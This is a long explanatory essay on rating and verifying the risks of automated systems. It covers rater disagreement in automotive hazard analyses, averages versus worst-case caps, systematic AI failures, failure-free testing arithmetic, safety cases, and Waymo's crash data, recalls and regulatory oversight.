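With AI, it is especially tempting to set the detection score too low. Suppose a system drafts prescriptions, and its dangerous errors score 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which multiply to 360. The hospital then has a pharmacist check the drafts and lowers the detection score to 2, so the product falls to 72. But automation bias could make the pharmacist miss many of the errors. A strong argument for the new table is that it would keep the priority high in both cases.

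### When experts disagree

The best-known flaw of risk ratings is that they depend on the rater. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) asked 12 car safety practitioners to rate two hazards of a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The practitioners worked in three groups of four, which the researchers reshuffled after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the practitioners received written rules for scoring severity and controllability.

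| | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| Round 2 | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| Round 3, with rules | Three different ratings | Three different ratings |
| Round 4, with rules | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group thought ordinary quality management was enough for a hazard that the other two placed one step below the strictest level. The rules helped only partly. Even when all three groups agreed on a rating of A, one had rated the severity higher than the others. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but the groups disagreed about exposure too.

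Engineers can easily disagree about exposure, because they can measure it by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts. Pulling out of a parking space happens on almost every drive, which suggests E4, but it might take up less than 1% of driving time, which suggests E2. A fault with S3 and C3 would be rated D with E4 and B with E2.

Agreement can be much higher under other conditions. In *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two trained engineers independently reviewed 3,000 car hazard analyses and agreed on about 90% of the entries. But they were checking existing answers about a single type of malfunction, which is easier than starting from scratch.

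AI models did badly at the same task. The best of nine, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 overall, where 1 is perfect. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, they gave a QM to 41% of the hazards that deserved an A, B or C, compared with 15% when they didn't have to. Newer models may do better, but a team should still test one on hazards with known ratings before using it to settle a disagreement.

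Psychological harm is harder still to rate. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had attended a 90-minute training session, but only about 19% of the variation in their severity scores came from differences between the replies. The rest came from the raters and from random error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies involving suicide or hallucinations than about those involving ADHD.

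The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood were also strongly correlated (0.91). The psychiatrists seem to have based both scores on one overall impression of danger. Multiplying the scores would count that impression twice and make the result look more rigorous than it is.

One remedy is to ask narrower questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a payment system for AI agents by answering 21 specific questions about each threat. The severity levels calculated from two raters' answers matched about 92% of the time.

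But raters can agree and still be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three AI judges agreed closely on the severity of AI agents' actions, yet all three underrated every case in which a later step made a harmful action worse. A rating also depends on the scheme used. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several systems for scoring software flaws and found that they agreed about as often as they would by chance, partly because they measure different things.

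Averaging the scores is a poor way to settle a dispute. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists followed different but coherent approaches, such as prioritizing the avoidance of direct harm or prioritizing empathy, and an average matched none of them. It is better for raters to score separately, compare their reasons and record what they could not resolve. If the harm could be severe and irreversible, the stricter rating should apply until someone finds better evidence.

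### What an average hides

An expected loss can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. In an invented example, a company sells a million insulin pumps and has to choose between two kinds of software. With the first, each pump learns from its own user, and errors occur one at a time. With the second, all the pumps run the same AI model, which works very well unless a faulty update reaches all of them at once.

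| | Individual software | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Separate errors | One faulty update |
| Chance in a given year | Almost certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| People injured if it happens | 10 | 8,000 |
| Average injuries per year | 10 | 8 |

A company that minimises expected loss chooses the shared model, but one with a *worst-case cap*, such as a rule against any product that could injure more than 100 people in one event, chooses the individual software.

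The argument for using the average is that fewer people are injured in the long run. The cap leads to two extra injuries a year, and someone injured alone matters as much as someone injured in a disaster. Governments and large companies make so many decisions of this kind that their total losses may come close to the average. An absolute cap is also hard to apply, because almost any large system could injure more than 100 people in some far-fetched scenario. A workable cap therefore limits the probability of a disaster, as the American target for catastrophic aviation failures does.

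One reason for the cap is that disasters do extra damage. Hospitals that can treat ten injured people properly may not be able to treat 8,000, so the average would understate the harm. Another is that the probability is a guess. If it were 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000, the two products would have the same average, and it would take centuries of data to tell the two probabilities apart.

The company may not have to choose, because it could update the pumps in batches of 10,000 and wait between batches. If it noticed the fault before the next batch, a bad update would injure about 80 people, which is below the cap, and the average would fall to 0.08 a year. A cap seems the better rule for large, irreversible harms whose probability nobody knows well, and the average for frequent losses that people can recover from.

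Averages per person can also hide harm that is small for each person but large in total. Suppose an AI billing system overcharges 20 million customers by $1.50 each. The harm to each customer would rate as negligible, but the total is $30 million, which would be catastrophic on the US military scale. As Vatanpour and colleagues note, ISO concedes in its description of the risk matrix that users cannot add up its ratings, so no number of low risks makes a medium one.

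*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) counts the scale of deployment as a separate risk factor. But a rating based only on total harm can also mislead. If 300 families each lose $100,000, the total is $30 million, and most people would consider that far worse than the same total spread across many people in small losses. A useful rating records both how badly each person is affected and how many people are affected.

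### When every copy makes the same mistake

Khlaaf (2023) was an early and strong critic of using hardware methods for AI. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argues that methods such as FMEA assume random failures, whereas software failures are *systematic*, meaning they recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. AI is harder still to assess, because developers design how a model learns but not exactly what it learns.

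Suppose 100,000 cars each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car breaks down per day, and the chance of ten or more breaking down on the same day is about 1 in nine million. But if all the cars run the same model and that model fails in an unusual kind of fog, thousands could break down in one morning. The yearly average might be the same, but a repair service that planned for one car a day could not cope.

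Khlaaf also objects that FMEA examines parts one by one, whereas harm can come from how parts interact, or from a system doing just what its developers intended. Khlaaf recommends starting with broader methods, such as the US military standard. Khlaaf also recommends that developers define an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions a system is meant for, and assess each intended use separately. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, and Khlaaf likewise sees no reason to start by assessing a general-purpose AI for every conceivable task.

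Defenders of the older methods can reasonably reply that testers can still measure an error rate, because the situations that trigger a model's mistakes often arise more or less at random, even if the mistakes are systematic. If low sun behind a traffic light confuses a car, testers can count how often that happens. The rate holds only where the sun and the streets are similar, which supports Khlaaf's call for a defined domain. FMEA can also help a team list failures and their effects, as long as nobody treats the occurrence score as a property of the model.

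Later work has moved partly toward Khlaaf's position. ISO's 2024 specification for AI in cars calls for a safety case instead of a failure rate, and Boston and colleagues adapted the military severity levels for AI agents. Frontier AI companies instead rate a model's most dangerous capabilities, but a hospital cannot tell from such a rating whether the same model is safe for checking prescriptions.

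### When the rater pays for the safeguards

Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values" because higher levels make development more expensive. A team can lower a rating without lying. A hazard scored S3, E4 and C3 is rated D. If the team decides that the situation is a little less common and that drivers are a little more capable, the scores become E3 and C2, and the rating falls to B. Each change might be defensible on its own, particularly when the classes are as vague as those for exposure.

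Boeing's optimistic rating of the 737 MAX software let the company avoid a redesign. Frontier AI companies also rate their own models, and a high rating can delay a release.

The developer's viewpoint can also determine which harms get rated. Tan and colleagues found that older work on software risk dealt mostly with threats to the organisation building the software. In one list of 12 risks, only safety concerned users, society or the environment, and in another list of 64, only two concerned users. A company working from such a list might rate the chance of missing a deadline but never consider the people its software could wrongly refuse a loan.

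Safety staff may have the opposite bias and rate a hazard too high, because they would be blamed for an accident but not for wasted money. Rating a hazard too high can also do harm if it draws engineers away from a worse one. The developer usually knows the product best, so excluding its engineers from the rating would be a mistake.

It would be better for the engineers to propose a rating and for someone without a stake in the budget to approve it. Anyone arguing for a lower score should also have to justify it, including when the argument is that a person would step in to prevent the harm. Canada's rule does the opposite by giving unknown answers the lowest risk score.

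### What a careful rater can still do with a matrix

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them, which seems right. A matrix is quick to use and good enough to distinguish a household robot that might drop a sock from one that might fall downstairs onto a child. Its ratings can also trigger a minimum set of safeguards, and filling it in forces people to state assumptions that others can challenge.

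A matrix can't show where to spend the next €100,000. Suppose that sum would prevent one injury every ten years if spent on a hazard rated high, or two injuries a year if spent on a hazard rated medium. Going by the ratings, the company would choose the first hazard, but spending the money on the second would prevent 20 times as many injuries. To find this out, the company has to estimate what each safeguard would achieve.

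A rater can also test how much a disputed score matters by making it one class worse and checking whether the required safeguards change. If they do, the team can investigate that score next; otherwise it can move on.

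## How are ratings checked before and after release?

Testing can settle some disputes about a rating, and it works best where failures are cheap. Suppose a manufacturer says that its washing machine misjudges fewer than one load in 100. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs about 300 washes in a row without a mistake, just as a carmaker would need about 300 successful drivers to support the best of the three main controllability classes. In general, to show with the same confidence that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about

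3 / p

trials in a row without a failure. Ten machines could do the 300 washes in about a week. The same rule puts the gravest claims almost out of reach.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| A washing machine misjudges fewer than 1 load in 100 | 300 washes |
| A self-driving car causes fewer deaths than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| A part meets the car standard's hardware target for level D, 1 failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours |
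| An aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

The figure for cars comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years.

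Safety engineers revisited this calculation in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. One asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would finish the test in 14 years. That is true, but driving 100,000 cars on public roads is no longer a test before release. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die over those 14 years.

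Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. This doesn't settle the question, because the calculation requires that nobody died, and the cars' software has changed many times over those miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, so it doesn't report deaths separately.

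### Building a safety case

When testing can't prove a claim directly, developers can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, as the UN rules for self-driving vehicles require. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, led the work on the standard.

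Waymo's safety case starts from the goal that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this down into hazards from the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and its day-to-day operation, and sets acceptance criteria for each. Waymo (2026) has published the criteria. A claim about school buses shows how the pieces of such a case fit together (this is a simplified illustration, not Waymo's own wording):

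- Claim: the car stays stopped for a school bus as long as the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.
- Argument: the claim holds if the car recognises the signals, keeps track of them while it waits, and has no other rule that tells it to drive on.
- Evidence: simulations, trials with a real bus on a closed track, and records from the road.
- Challenge: someone who did not build the system looks for situations in which the argument breaks down.

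The challenge is the part a company is most likely to neglect, because its staff want the claim to be true. A good challenger might ask what a car stopped for a school bus does if it must also make way for an emergency vehicle. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on too early. The filing also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, so a conflict between two rules may have contributed.

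A safety case can use small tests because it splits a claim into parts. To show that a car passes a stopped bus less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 encounters without an error, which is feasible on a track and in simulation. But connecting the parts into an argument takes judgement, and a long document full of good evidence can still rest on one bad assumption, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

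### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers can test a fallback by causing a failure on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. They might cut the power to a sensor, delay a message or feed the software a wrong reading, and then check whether the fallback works.

This saves an enormous amount of testing. Take a car whose main steering motor fails once in 10 million trips, with a backup that fails to take over one time in ten. Both fail together once in 100 million trips, and showing this by ordinary driving would take about 300 million trips. With fault injection, engineers need about 30 million trips for the main motor and only about 30 deliberate failures for the backup. (With two separate tests at 95% confidence, the combined confidence could be as low as 90%.)

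The benefit of planting faults depends on whether they resemble real ones. Switching off the main motor in a workshop doesn't show what happens when water gets into both motors. When researchers planted 100 errors in documents for an auditing system, their monitoring caught none of them, which was useful to learn.

Netflix rehearses failures with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours. If the backup fails, some viewers lose their film for a while, and engineers are at their desks to fix it. Nobody could switch off the brakes of cars in traffic, so the more severe the failure, the more a rehearsal has to rely on simulations and closed tracks.

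Waymo used simulation to replay fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover mistakes that people make, so Waymo would not have learned from them that its cars might stop for a school bus and then drive on.

### What US crash reports show

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving vehicles with automation above level 1. The reports were meant mainly to reveal defects, so companies had to include very minor incidents. In June 2025, the agency raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for ordinary drivers. Companies still don't have to report the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

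The most thorough independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They started with 1,692 federal records on highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, events on private land and incidents that weren't crashes, which left 736. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the crashes to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

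Waymo publishes its own comparison, using a method from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025).

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Allowance for crashes people don't report | Leaves out minor Waymo crashes | Raises the human rate for injury crashes |
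| Police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer than human drivers | Not among the main results |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | Not compared | 95% fewer |

The 68% reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, so random variation can't explain it. The choice of human baseline matters more. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo puts them at 6.71. Waymo's figure gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars had a rate of 0.67 in San Francisco, which is about half the human rate even with the lower baseline. So it seems safe to conclude that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets,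 although the exact percentage is doubtful.

The evidence gets weaker as severity rises. Waymo's 95% reduction means about three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58, which is strong evidence. The IIHS data on deaths provide almost no evidence, because human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about a third of the time.

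Both studies also exclude freeways, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to be compared. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That is a real benefit, but it is weak evidence of how well the software drives.

### Grading AI incidents by severity

The federal crash reports grade the worst injury in each crash as none, minor, moderate, serious or fatal. Police use a different scale, and Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to adopt it so that researchers can compare federal and police reports directly. Severity grades are useful because most reported crashes are trivial. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes.

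Databases for AI in general are much rougher. The AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020, mostly from news reports, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade the harm in them. In 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed separate categories for incidents, serious incidents and hazards. A serious incident might involve a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet.

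A hospital or a bank can use these databases to decide what kinds of harm to include in a rating, but not to estimate how likely each harm is. Nobody counts how often the same systems worked properly, and journalists are more likely to report a dramatic failure than a dull one. Graders also have to choose between the harm that happened and the harm that could have happened. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing hurts nobody, but the same mistake could kill a child. The potential harm is usually the better guide for checking a severity rating.

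### When the fix doesn't work

Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses. The company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law.

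Waymo filed a formal recall in December that listed no collisions. A robotaxi recall can consist entirely of a software update, and every affected car already had the update when Waymo filed. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after the update.

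These incidents undermine the claim that the failure has become rare. The failure is still just as severe, since a child hit by a car could die. A company that takes its safety case seriously would withdraw the claim and add another safeguard until it had better evidence. One such safeguard is avoiding schools twice a day, as the district wanted, which wouldn't rely on the software to recognise the bus.

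In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because they might enter closed construction zones, as some had done in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November, California's motor vehicle department barred the company's robotaxis from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said three had driven into restricted zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

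Days later, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, alongside the one for junctions where people direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes and said the problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

In the car standard's terms, a software update is supposed to make the failure less frequent, while a ban cuts the exposure to zero. The ban works at once, and nobody has to prove that the new software is better. But passengers lose the faster route, and some may drive themselves instead.

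A restriction works only if it covers the right conditions. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo's cars slowed down but then drove into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April 2026, the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In November, several cars still got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco.

### Is it enough to be safer than the average driver?

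Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that it isn't. William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. They accept that self-driving cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they want the cars to meet other conditions as well:

- The cars must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. Halving road deaths would be unacceptable to many people if every remaining victim were a child at a school bus.
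- They must not drive negligently. A person who has saved 1,000 lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide", and a computer shouldn't either.
- Their developers should follow the industry's own safety standards, including UL 4600.
- They must satisfy regulators on individual dangerous features, and their makers must deal with ethical and equity concerns.

Koopman and Widen also distrust the average. The human baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A new robotaxi could beat that baseline because it has automatic braking, even if its software drove worse than a person would in the same car. More than a year before the San Francisco blackout, they warned that an average can miss common-cause failures, such as a power cut that affects traffic lights.

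Crash data can test some of these conditions. For instance, Koopman and Widen worry that robotaxis could brake so oddly that other drivers keep running into them, while the companies blame those drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The study included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to rule out a higher risk for them. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, so a shift of risk onto cyclists looks unlikely.

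The reply is that people also die while safer cars are held back. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

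Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers. If a total ban moved four million miles a week back to human drivers, there would be roughly 12 more injury crashes each week.

This is a strong argument against banning Waymo altogether. It is much weaker for a new company, because the benefit of early release depends on the cars being safer, and nobody can know in advance whether they will cause fewer deaths. It also doesn't justify leaving a known fault that the company could easily avoid. Keeping robotaxis away from schools for an hour or two a day would lose very little of the benefit. Koopman and Widen's conditions are most convincing when they lead to targeted restrictions like this one.

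### Who checks the checkers?

Independent researchers depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Teoh and colleagues could not verify Waymo's mileage figures, and nearly all the crash descriptions they read were partly blacked out, some completely. Their decisions about which crashes to count were subjective, though each one required either agreement between at least two of the three researchers or a discussion among all three.

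Regulators can demand more information, as NHTSA did after the reports from Austin, when it gave Waymo until 20 January to explain its response. But the agency relies on companies to report crashes honestly. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash, and in 2024 it had to accept a formal agreement with NHTSA as a result.

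The US government doesn't approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and, as Koopman and Widen point out, don't have to follow UL 4600 or ISO 26262. In Europe, independent bodies test a vehicle before it gets official approval, much as notified bodies examine some products under other EU laws. Canada's peer reviewers have a similar role, as will the auditors Illinois will require for frontier AI developers.

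An auditor hired by the company may see far more than an outside researcher, including the safety case and internal test results. Waymo has had its remote assistance programme audited this way, and the auditor found that it followed industry best practice. But good procedures don't guarantee enough staff for an emergency like the San Francisco blackout. Readers of an audit should therefore check which conditions it covered, who paid for it and whether the auditor could publish an unfavourable result.

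IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. IIHS researchers want companies to report their mileage by month and place, and want NHTSA to forbid them from blacking out whole descriptions. Robotaxi companies already record every trip, so reporting the mileage would be easy and inexpensive.
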